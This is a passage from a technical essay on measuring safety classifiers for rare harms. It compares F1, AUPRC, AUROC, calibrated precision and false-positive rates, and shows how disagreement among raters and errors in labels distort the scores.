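The threshold still depends on how good the classifier is, as the next table shows.

| Measure | Best attainable score | Threshold | False alarms accepted for one more catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
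| F2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 16 |
| F0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| F0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 3.2 |

A company might choose F0.5 to protect users from wrongful suspensions. It would then accept about two false alarms for every five extra harmful items it caught if its classifier were strong, but about 16 if the classifier were weak, which is the opposite of what it intended.

For a particular classifier and prevalence, some value of β will produce the same decisions as weighting missed harm and false alarms by how bad each is. In the example with six groups, β = 0.5 selects the same messages as the suspension rule, and β = 10 selects the same ones as the threat rule. But the developer needs to know the weights to find the right β, and has to check it again whenever the classifier or the traffic changes, so it is simpler to use the weights directly.

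### Hand and Christen's objection

Hand and Christen reached a similar criticism without considering thresholds. They rewrote F1 as an ordinary weighted average of recall R and precision P:

F1 = wR + (1 − w)P, where w = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN).

The weight on recall, w, is the number of harmful items divided by the sum of the harmful and the flagged items, so it falls as a classifier flags more. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier in the message example flags 10,890 messages in a million, which makes w 0.08. The stricter classifier from the section on prevalence flags about 1,100, which makes w 0.48. Christen and colleagues compare F1 to an elastic ruler, and Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method being evaluated.

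The objection is weaker than it looks, because F1 applies the same formula to every classifier. As Christen and colleagues explain, van Rijsbergen assumed that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall but would refuse to make the same trade again. A user with these preferences wants the weights to change. This is plausible for someone searching a library, who may care less about the tenth relevant paper than the first. It is less plausible for safety classifiers, where a fixed weight for each type of error fits better, because a missed threat does no less damage when the classifier has also raised thousands of false alarms.

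Hand and Christen suggest setting the thresholds so that all the methods flag the same number of items, which gives precision and recall the same weights for every method. F1 then ranks the methods in the same order as a simple count of the harmful items each one catches. This suits a team of reviewers who can read only a fixed number of messages a day. They also suggest averaging precision and recall with weights chosen in advance. If precision and recall are weighted equally, the message classifier scores 0.49 and the stricter one 0.57, a much smaller gap than between their F1 scores of 0.15 and 0.57.

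F*, the name Hand and colleagues gave the Jaccard index, selects the same classifier and threshold as F1, so switching to it does not address the objection. It does make the trade easier to see, because at the threshold that maximizes F*, 1/F* is the number of false alarms accepted to catch one more harmful item.

### Can F1 compare classifiers without setting their thresholds?

A defender of F1 can reply that it is only a summary for comparing classifiers and that developers can set thresholds another way. Christen and colleagues criticize F1 but still call it a useful numerical summary. Lipton and colleagues accept that a contest sometimes needs a single measure to pick a winner, but add that changing the measure can change the best thresholds.

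The reply works when the classifiers flag equal numbers of items. Otherwise, comparing them by F1 penalises developers who set their thresholds to suit the harm. In the threat example, the company's preferred threshold has an F1 of 0.16, and a customer comparing thresholds by F1 would instead choose the F1-maximising one, which misses 410 more threats. Developers who want to rank highly on F1 therefore have a reason to adopt its trade between missed harm and false alarms, at least for the version they submit.

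Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1. Readers who also know the number of harmful items can then decide for themselves how much weight to give missed harm and false alarms.

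## What does F1 measure when people disagree about what is harmful?

An F1 score measures how closely a classifier's output matches the reference labels for which items are harmful. It also measures how well the classifier detects harm if those labels are right. When people dispute the labels, a low score may be due to a mistake by the labellers or a different definition of harm, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

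### Agreement between two raters

Researchers also use the F1 formula to measure agreement between two raters when neither is treated as the reference. Evans calls this the index of "positive specific agreement" and takes the idea from a 2005 paper by Hripcsak and Rothschild. Let *a* be the number of items that both raters call harmful, *b* the number that only the first calls harmful, and *c* the number that only the second calls harmful. Their positive specific agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c), which is F1.

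F1 between two raters is the same whichever one is treated as the classifier, because switching their roles just swaps precision and recall. *RLIMS-P*, which describes a tool for extracting facts about proteins from research papers, uses F1 to compare two curators who had marked up the same 34 abstracts.

The first section's interpretation of F1 as a probability applies naturally to two raters. If we pick one of their "harmful" verdicts at random, F1 is the chance that the other rater also judged that item harmful.

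The F1 between two judges can be much lower than the share of items they agree on. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two AI judges, Llama Guard and one based on a DeepSeek model, on 400 chatbot responses. Both called 36 responses unsafe and 325 safe, and they disagreed about the other 39. They agreed on 90% of the responses, but the F1 between them is only 0.65. The DeepSeek judge missed 42% of the responses that Llama Guard called unsafe, and Llama Guard missed 27% of those that the DeepSeek judge called unsafe.

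A short formula connects the two kinds of agreement. Let D be the share of items on which the raters disagree and q the average of the shares that each calls harmful. Then

**F1 = 1 − D/(2q).**

F1 is 1 minus van Rijsbergen's E, calculated here from shares of items instead of counts. If two raters agree on 99% of items and each calls half of them harmful, their F1 is 0.99. If each calls 1% harmful, it is 0.50. If each calls 0.5% harmful, it is 0, because they never call the same item harmful.

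### Mistakes in the labels

Label errors that hardly matter on a balanced test set can ruin F1 when harm is rare. Suppose that labellers recognise 90% of harmful messages and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, and that a perfect classifier is scored against their labels. In a million messages with 1,000 harmful ones, the labellers mark 10,890 as harmful, including 900 that really are. The perfect classifier flags the right 1,000, so the two lists have 900 messages in common, and

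F1 = 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 10,890) = 0.151.

This is the message example from the first section, except that the labellers make the mistakes instead of the classifier. F1 is symmetric, so the score is the same. The perfect classifier appears to have a recall of 0.08 because it doesn't flag the 9,990 harmless messages that the labellers marked as harmful by mistake. On a balanced test set, the same labellers would give it an F1 of 0.94.

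The false-positive rate is much less affected. The labellers call 989,110 messages harmless, and the perfect classifier flags 100 of those, so its measured rate is 0.01% instead of 0.

Even if the labellers never missed a harmful message, a perfect classifier could score 0.90 at this prevalence only if they wrongly marked no more than about one harmless message in 4,500. Rechecking the positive labels would help a great deal. If a new labeller with the same error rates reviewed just the 10,890 marked messages, about 910 would keep their label, 810 of them correctly, and the perfect classifier's F1 would rise to 0.85. This assumes that the two labellers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely for messages that confuse everyone.

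### A narrow policy and a broad one

Labellers who make no mistakes can still disagree if they follow different policies. Suppose that, among a million items, a narrow policy counts 100 as harmful, and a broad one counts those 100 and 200 more. One classifier follows the narrow policy perfectly, and another the broad one. The table shows each classifier's scores under the other's policy.

| | Narrow classifier, broad labels | Broad classifier, narrow labels |
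|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 0.02% |
| Items on which the policies agree | 99.98% | 99.98% |

Neither classifier has made an error by its own policy, but the F1 of each is halved. If the broad policy covers k times as many items as the narrow one, F1 is 2/(1 + k), however many harmless items there are. F1 is therefore 0.80 when k is 1.5 and 0.18 when k is 10.

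The false-positive rate barely changes because there are so many undisputed harmless items. It changes much more on an enriched test set, which has fewer of them. If evaluators keep the 300 harmful or disputed items and add only 300 clearly harmless ones, the broad classifier's false-positive rate under the narrow policy is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, Cisco, 2026) reports a similar effect from a change of definition. A language model applies a long rule document, called a constitution, for each category of harm. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, it gave an F1 of 0.47 and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians.

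After several revisions, F1 was 0.65 and the false-positive rate was 1.2%. The published rates imply that about 40 of the conversations counted as harassment, and that the number caught rose from 14 to 21 while false alarms fell from six to four. A net change of nine decisions out of 392 therefore raised F1 by 0.18.

### How much do people disagree about harm?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These cases are hard to define, and OpenAI warns that because they are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

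Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. They were judging the models' responses, not which users were in distress, so their agreement doesn't measure how reliably clinicians could label messages for a detector. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the formula above implies that two raters could disagree on at most 40 messages in a million and still reach an F1 of 0.80.

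Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how disagreement among raters affects a classifier's scores. They used 1.8 million online comments from a data set by Google's Jigsaw unit, in which between four and ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not. They scored classifiers against the individual raters' verdicts instead of the majority verdict, which evaluators normally use as the label.

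The researchers first separated lasting differences of opinion from slips, using comments that some raters had seen twice. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time. If a rater departs from their usual verdict with probability p, two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), so a 29% conflict rate puts p at about 0.18. The researchers used these estimates to remove the slips from each comment's tally, then scored the classifiers against the remaining votes.

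They reported precision and recall, which give the F1 scores in this table.

| Classifier | F1 against the majority label | F1 against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the majority | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Popular design from Jigsaw's public competition | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The real model's AUROC also fell, from 0.97 to 0.73. Although the model has plenty of room to improve when judged by the majority labels, it scores only 0.09 below a classifier that always sides with the majority when both are judged by the raters' own views.

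Gordon and colleagues describe the always-majority scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of F1. As the previous section explained, flagging an item raises F1 if its chance of being harmful is more than half the current F1. A classifier with an F1 of 0.60 could therefore raise its score by also flagging comments that 40% of raters consider toxic. The majority rule's recall is 0.49, so about half of all "toxic" verdicts are on comments it does not flag.

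They also cite a study of 24,000 tweets in which the reported agreement between coders was 92%, although a majority of coders called only 5% of the tweets hateful and all of them did so for only 1.3%. If 92% was the rate at which two coders agreed, and each called 5% of tweets hateful, the F1 between them was about 0.20.

More recent work on chatbots also found frequent disagreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that new annotators agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix, the data set that includes WildGuardTest. They changed the labels of 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Disagreement was greater for disguised prompts. If about half of the prompts were harmful, the F1 between the old and new labels would be about 0.73.

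Several classifiers score higher than that on WildGuardTest, including LR-GUARD, which scored 0.89 after training on WildGuard data. It may have learned the project's conventions as well as how to recognise harm. The comparison is rough because humans checked the test labels, which may therefore be more reliable than the labels on the prompts the new annotators saw.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that the explanation for disagreement depends on the case. They studied a data set in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicted the rater's verdicts from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They then compared these rules with rules fitted to expert labels.

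Some raters had misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but marked a conversation unsafe if the user had said something offensive. Others had found a gap in the instructions, which didn't specify whether a chatbot must object when a user says something hateful or may change the subject. The experts considered changing the subject safe, but some raters did not.

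A third group of differences seemed to come from values. When a chatbot responded warmly to a user who claimed that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Better training can fix the first problem and clearer instructions can fix the second, but neither will make people share values. Any of these causes can produce a low F1 between raters, so evaluators need to read some of the disputed items before choosing a remedy.

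### When disagreement makes F1 look better

Most disagreement lowers F1, but some ways of handling it raise the score. The simplest is to drop disputed items from the test set. In the example with two policies, removing the 200 disputed items gives both classifiers an F1 of 1.00, although they would still treat those items in opposite ways on a live service. Gordon and colleagues object to this because it removes the hardest items and hides views that users still hold.

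F1 can also be too high if the labels come from a model similar to the one under test, because any errors the two models share count as correct answers. If a model with the message classifier's error rates supplied the reference labels, an exact copy of that model would score 1.00 against them, while a perfect classifier would score 0.15. Real classifiers are not exact copies, and Oesterling and colleagues found that even language models from the same family gave conflicting labels on at least 10% of a set of responses about drugs and weapons.

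Berlin and Swanda test their definitions with models from different companies, on the grounds that related models share biases. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 items from nine data sets, combining checks by several language models with human adjudication. People can correct the models' shared errors only on the items they review.

Developers can also raise a score by correcting labels selectively. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a safety classifier. Its developers used their own written rules to review 1,420 of its failures on an English benchmark. They concluded that 77% of its misses were harmless items that the benchmark had mislabelled, such as obvious exaggeration and requests to paraphrase a sentence. They attributed only 3% of its false alarms to labelling errors. They then calculated "de-noised" scores with the corrected labels.

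The developers may well be right about these items. But if the benchmark's annotators labelled too much as harmful, as the developers believe, they probably also did so on some items that the classifier flagged. Those items still count as true positives, because the review covered only failures.

Correcting labels only where a classifier appears to be wrong can inflate its F1. In an invented example, a classifier has 850 true positives, 150 misses and 40 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.90. Relabelling 77% of the misses as harmless and 3% of the false alarms as harmful raises it to 0.96. If a tenth of the true positives also turned out to be harmless, F1 would fall back to 0.91. A fair correction would review a random sample of all the items, or at least as many of the classifier's apparent successes as its failures.

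*CourtGuard* (2026) also describes changing labels on several benchmarks to fit a single policy, but adds that the original labels were not necessarily wrong, because each benchmark had its own definition of harm.

### Do clear definitions solve the problem?

A company could reply that it has a written policy, perhaps based on law, and that opinions about harm are irrelevant. If the policy bans instructions for making a controlled drug, a rater who sees no harm in them has mislabelled the item. This is a good objection to scoring every classifier against individual raters' opinions. Disagreement with a policy is a reason to change it, but a classifier that enforces the policy correctly shouldn't get a lower score.

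Berlin and Swanda provide evidence that detailed rules help labelers agree. They asked pairs of language models to label real ChatGPT conversations for harassment, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the full rule document. For one pair, disagreements about the user's intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations.

These rates cover all conversations, most of which are plainly harmless, so they don't measure how well the models agree on harassment itself. With one disagreement per 1,000 conversations, the F1 between two models is 0.95 if both call nine others harassment, but 0.67 if both call only one other harassment. Berlin and Swanda caution that they had as few as 16 positive cases of harassment.

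The same problem affects their comparison of short definitions. They had one model apply definitions from OpenAI, Meta and others to the HarmBench conversations. For non-violent crime, any two sources disagreed on between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000. For hate speech, they disagreed on only 3 to 20, which Berlin and Swanda attribute to the category's clear boundaries. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so it may contain very little hate speech. If two definitions each covered 30 conversations per 1,000 and disagreed on 20, their F1 would be 0.67.

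People also need to follow the definition. Berlin and Swanda gave their human annotators the full document, which listed piracy as a non-violent crime, but three out of four did not flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film. HarmBench has about 100 similar requests, so this one misreading could explain most of the annotators' disagreements. Three humans disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models reading the same document.

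Even when given the full rules, three leading models had 191 disagreements about the ChatGPT conversations. A check of some of these found that the models often cited different provisions of the same document, and that the right answer depended on how suspicious a reader was of the user.

Clear definitions therefore make F1 more meaningful for a company that tests a classifier against its own policy, but they don't make scores comparable between companies. For example, Berlin and Swanda's first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, some of which another company could reasonably count as harassment.

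### Reporting how well the raters agree

The easiest remedy is to have a second person label part of the test set and to publish the F1 between the two raters beside the classifier's. If two raters have an F1 of 0.73 and two classifiers score 0.86 and 0.88, the difference between the classifiers may come from which rater's conventions each one follows.

The F1 between two raters is a useful comparison for a classifier's F1, but a classifier can exceed it. If two raters each have the error rates from the earlier example and make their mistakes independently, their F1 with each other is only 0.08. A perfect classifier would score 0.15 against either of them, because it adds no errors of its own. Raters who share a misunderstanding can have a high F1 with each other and both be wrong.

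For rare harms, a random sample would contain too few positives to measure the raters' agreement. Evaluators can instead oversample items that a classifier flags as possibly harmful, then weight the results to match live traffic. Berlin and Swanda did this with 200 flagged and 1,000 apparently harmless conversations per category. The estimates are still imprecise. One of their disagreement rates was 1.6 per 1,000, with a margin of error of 2.1.

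### Scoring under several policies

Another approach is to score one classifier under several definitions of harm. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark in which each item has one of five severity levels. Strict labels count the top four levels as harmful, moderate labels the top three, and loose labels the top two. The next table shows results for Qwen3Guard on 2,000 prompts, along with two calculated baselines.

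| Labels | Harmful prompts | Always-flag baseline | Perfect strict classifier | Qwen3Guard, strict mode | Qwen3Guard, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 750 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Loose | 500 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Ding and colleagues regard such falls as a sign that classifiers are brittle. But a classifier that followed the strict policy perfectly would also lose a third of its F1 under the loose labels. Strict mode scores between 82% and 83% of that perfect classifier's F1 in every row, so the change of labels accounts for nearly all of strict mode's fall. The table is more useful to customers, since it shows that a company with a loose policy should choose loose mode.

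Ding and colleagues' own classifier, FlexGuard, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and the user sets a different threshold for each policy. With tuned thresholds, its F1 was 0.84, 0.83 and 0.78 on the three sets of labels. Qwen3Guard scored 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 with thresholds tuned in the same way.

The benchmark's labels may favour FlexGuard. A language model proposed them before people corrected them, and the same model may have scored FlexGuard's training data. The proposing model's rate of agreement with humans was 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses. Ding and colleagues report exactly the same rates for Doubao-1.6-Pro, the model they chose to score the training data.

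Tuning a threshold to maximise F1 on one dataset can also lower F1 on another. On chatbot responses under the moderate labels, the classifier WildGuard-7B's F1 fell from 0.775 with its default settings to 0.5455 with a threshold tuned on a separate validation set. A program that flagged everything would also score 0.5455.

Some tests for image classifiers focus on images whose label depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a classifier under one policy and tests it under others, with five policies in total. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs two policies that give opposite verdicts on the same image, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores 0, whether it flags everything or nothing, while random guessing would score 25%.

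This is a stricter test than F1 of whether a model can follow a policy. But it can't predict the number of false alarms on a live service, because it leaves out the images on which all the policies agree.

### Soft labels and group labels

Evaluators can also use soft labels instead of choosing a single label for each item. An item that 40% of raters consider harmful then counts as 0.4 of a harmful item and 0.6 of a harmless one. Flagging it adds 0.4 to the true positives and 0.6 to the false positives, while not flagging it adds 0.4 to the false negatives. On the Jigsaw data, a classifier that always predicts the majority label has a soft F1 of 0.52. The figure of 0.60 given earlier is higher because Gordon and colleagues first removed the stray votes.

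They add that evaluators should score the classifier's final decision. A model could correctly predict that 40% of people will find a comment toxic, but a website still has to delete the comment or leave it up, and some people will think either choice is wrong.

Soft labels count every rater equally, so they can hide disagreement between groups. An item that 20% of raters consider harmful might be mildly annoying to people of all kinds, or deeply offensive to one minority. Separate labels for each group would show the difference, and a service could then report recall and the false-positive rate against each group's labels.

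How much this would reveal depends on whether people's backgrounds predict their labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, found that Republicans labelled more posts as hate speech than other political groups did. The link between ideology and hate speech labels was statistically clear but weak, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a safety data set with 123 ratings per item. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the raters' demographics barely predicted their ratings. Separate labels for each demographic group would therefore miss most of the disagreement in that data set.

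Oesterling and colleagues found rules that distinguished demographic groups, and most groups considered some items unsafe that the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a classifier flags whatever any group considers harmful. Added rules can only make a classifier flag more content, so the method protects groups that find more content harmful but gives no weight to groups that find less of it harmful and may object to its removal.

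## Do precision-recall curves and false-positive rates tell us more?

Precision-recall curves and false-positive rates do tell us more, but each has a weakness. The area under a precision-recall curve depends on prevalence, as F1 does, so it also looks better on an enriched test set. The area under the ROC curve and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence, but both can look excellent when most flags are wrong. If developers publish recall and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold, readers can estimate the precision they would get on their own traffic.

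### Two curves from one classifier

A curve shows a classifier's performance at every threshold instead of one. The next table shows this for the invented classifier from the earlier threat example. The classifier sorts a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, into six groups by score, and each row lowers the threshold by one group. The last column gives the precision the classifier would have on a balanced test set.

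| Groups flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Precision on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.36 | 0.004% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top two | 0.56 | 0.02% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 0.76 | 0.10% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Top four | 0.91 | 0.39% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top five | 0.97 | 0.98% | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| All six | 1.00 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.50 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots recall against the false-positive rate.

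Both curves require a score for each item, but many safety classifiers built on language models return only a label. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts such a classifier to a local language setting, recovers a score from the probability the model assigned to its answer. Customers who receive only labels can measure only one point on each curve.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Researchers often summarise the precision-recall curve by the area under it, AUPRC. A common way to calculate this area, called average precision, is to set the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn and average the resulting precisions. In the table, the precision is 0.90 at the scores of the first 360 harmful messages, 0.70 at those of the next 200, and so on, which gives an AUPRC of 0.58.

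A classifier with no skill has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, because the fraction of its flags that are correct equals the fraction of messages that are harmful. Here the prevalence is 0.001, so an AUPRC of 0.58 is a strong result. On an enriched test set, the no-skill AUPRC can be very high. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) point out in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* that 90% of the items in one common image test count as anomalies, so random guessing scores about 0.90.

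Neither precision nor recall uses true negatives, so AUPRC, like F1, would not change if evaluators padded the test set with greetings that score below every harmful message.

Switching from F1 to AUPRC does not correct for an enriched test set. On a balanced set, the classifier in the table would have an AUPRC of 0.98. Brabec and colleagues show that the AUPRC ranking of two classifiers can also reverse as prevalence changes, even though AUPRC averages over all thresholds. They consider a precision-recall curve of little value without a stated prevalence.

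### The area under the ROC curve

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A classifier with no skill has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. The classifier in the table has an AUROC of 0.984 on both a balanced set and the million messages.

A classifier with this score can still have very poor precision. At the threshold that catches 97% of the harmful messages, the classifier flags about ten harmless messages for each harmful one. Any given harmless message is very unlikely to be flagged, but there are 999,000 of them. The hijacked-agent detector described earlier is a real example, with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 0.076.

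AUROC also depends heavily on thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, 94% of its shortfall from a perfect score comes from the 30 harmful messages in the lowest group, which the service can catch only by flagging everything. If a developer improved the classifier so that these 30 scored higher than 90% of the harmless messages, AUROC would rise to 0.996, but the service would still have to flag about 100,000 harmless messages to catch them.

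AUROC is independent of prevalence, but that doesn't make it reliable on small samples. In simulations by Hermary and colleagues, random predictions had an average AUROC of 0.5, but a single run could score about 0.75 by chance. One would expect variation that wide if a test set contained only one positive item.

### Which area is better for rare events?

The case for precision-recall curves over ROC curves rests partly on how people read the two plots. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on the ROC curve, a classifier caught 500 positives in both cases but raised 160 false alarms on the balanced data and 1,600 on the imbalanced data. Precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but the ROC plot didn't change.

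They then tested five programs that look for microRNA genes on 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were genuine. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but nearly twice the AUPRC, 0.106. Both beat the no-skill AUPRC of 0.008. A biologist checking the candidates in order of score would probably prefer MiRFinder.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides nothing. One point on their simulated curve gave a precision of 0.87 when 10% of the items were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate both figures from the ROC curve. In their view, AUROC measures only the classifier, while AUPRC also depends on the data set.

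They also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from AUPRC by subtracting the no-skill level, dividing by it or rescaling the result. None of these worked, because the effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. For example, the AUPRC of the classifier in the table is about twice the no-skill level on a balanced set and about 580 times that level at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.80, one of which ranked positives much better near the top of the list. Richardson and colleagues accept that the full area can't distinguish such classifiers, and suggest measuring only the area under the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is below a limit. They used a limit of 10%, which is too high for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a classifier that caught every harmful item would have a precision of only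 1% at that limit.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. They start by writing both areas in terms of the false-positive rate:

**AUROC = 1 − average of FPR**

**AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / f)**

Both averages are over thresholds set at each positive item's score, and f is the share of all items flagged at each threshold. Dividing by f gives false alarms more weight near the top of the ranking, where the classifier has flagged few items.

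AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to ranking errors near the top. Suppose a classifier ranks a set of messages, 1,000 of which are harmful. In one error, a harmless message is ranked first and a harmful one second. In another, a harmless message is ranked 999th and the 100th harmful message is ranked 1,000th. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by the same amount. But the first swap raises precision at the harmful message's score from 0.5 to 1, while the second raises it from 0.1000 to 0.1001, so the first raises AUPRC about 5,000 times as much. A service that flags the top 2,000 messages would gain nothing from either swap, because it flags all four messages anyway.

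This weighting can disadvantage groups in which positives are rarer. McDermott and colleagues simulated a population with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ranking raised AUPRC most. Performance improved mainly in the first group, and the second group's AUROC fell in the more realistic version of the simulation. The effect was mild on four real data sets, but it grew with the difference in prevalence between groups. A developer who pools several languages or categories of harm could have the same problem.

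"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC when nobody knows how the model will be used or when misses are especially serious, and AUPRC when false alarms are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern. It also found 424 papers that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim and 135 cited only works that don't make it.

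McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't settle the choice between AUROC and AUPRC. But their advice to use AUROC when misses are much worse than false alarms doesn't suit very rare harms. In the threat example, the company considered one missed threat as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, yet its best threshold still had a false-positive rate below 1%, so the other 99% of the ROC plot's horizontal axis was irrelevant to it. AUPRC gives more weight to the part of the ranking such a company uses, although the company would learn more from precision and recall at its own threshold.

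### Calculating AUPRC at a chosen prevalence

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, keep AUPRC but remove its dependence on the test set's prevalence. They choose a reference prevalence, π₀, and weight the false positives to match it:

**calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).**

Here π is the prevalence in the test set, and w is the ratio of harmless to harmful items at the reference prevalence divided by the same ratio in the test set. Suppose the message classifier from the first section has 900 true positives and 10 false positives on a balanced test set. For a reference prevalence of 0.1%, w is 999, and calibrated precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 0.083. Using calibrated precision at every threshold gives a calibrated AUPRC, and combining it with recall gives a calibrated F1.

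For the classifier with six groups, calibrated AUPRC takes these values:

| Reference prevalence | Calibrated AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0.23 |

Siblini and colleagues checked their formula on card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. Its results were very close to the average of 1,000 trials in which they discarded transactions at random to reach the reference prevalence.

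They suggest several uses. A company whose AUPRC falls from one month to the next could find out whether the model got worse or fraud became rarer. A supplier and a customer could write a reference prevalence into a contract. Before deploying a model, developers could use the lowest prevalence they expect, to see the worst case.

The choice of reference prevalence also affects which model ranks first. On four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, AUPRC calibrated to a 50% prevalence agreed more closely with AUROC than with ordinary AUPRC. Using 50% as a neutral default would therefore lose the emphasis on false alarms that makes AUPRC useful for rare events.

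Researchers still use the method. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, reports a calibrated F1. But calibrated AUPRC, like ordinary AUPRC, averages over thresholds that a service would never use.

### The false-positive rate on its own

The false-positive rate measures how often a classifier flags harmless messages, which F1 and AUPRC do not. *TWGuard* includes it because false alarms in deployment annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

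A low false-positive rate can still affect many people. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its classifier, HERALD, wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven benchmarks. At a rate of 1.5%, a million harmless prompts would produce 15,000 false flags. A user's chance of being wrongly flagged also grows with use. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages to a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

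The average also depends on which harmless prompts the evaluators chose. HERALD flagged no coding or school mathematics problems, but flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. A general-purpose chatbot might therefore have a far higher false-positive rate than the average.

Some classifiers have much lower rates. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for the responses of two models, or 400 and 100 per million. It warns that nobody fully checked the supposedly harmless data, so some of the flags may be correct. One mislabelled response in 10,000 could account for the entire 0.01% rate.

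A classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false-positive rate of 0, so developers need to report the rate together with recall.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers often set the threshold so that the classifier flags a chosen share of harmless items, and then report its recall. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that harmless prompts dominate real traffic. This makes classifiers easy to compare, because they all raise the same number of false alarms on the test set.

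Standard false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% are too high for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier with perfect recall would have a precision of 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 2% at 5%, and 1% at 10%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% for its precision to reach 50%.

The alternative is to fix precision. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses a measure based on the highest recall a classifier can reach while keeping the share of flags that are wrong below a limit. This suits a review team that wants, say, at least half of its cases to be genuine, but the result holds only at one prevalence.

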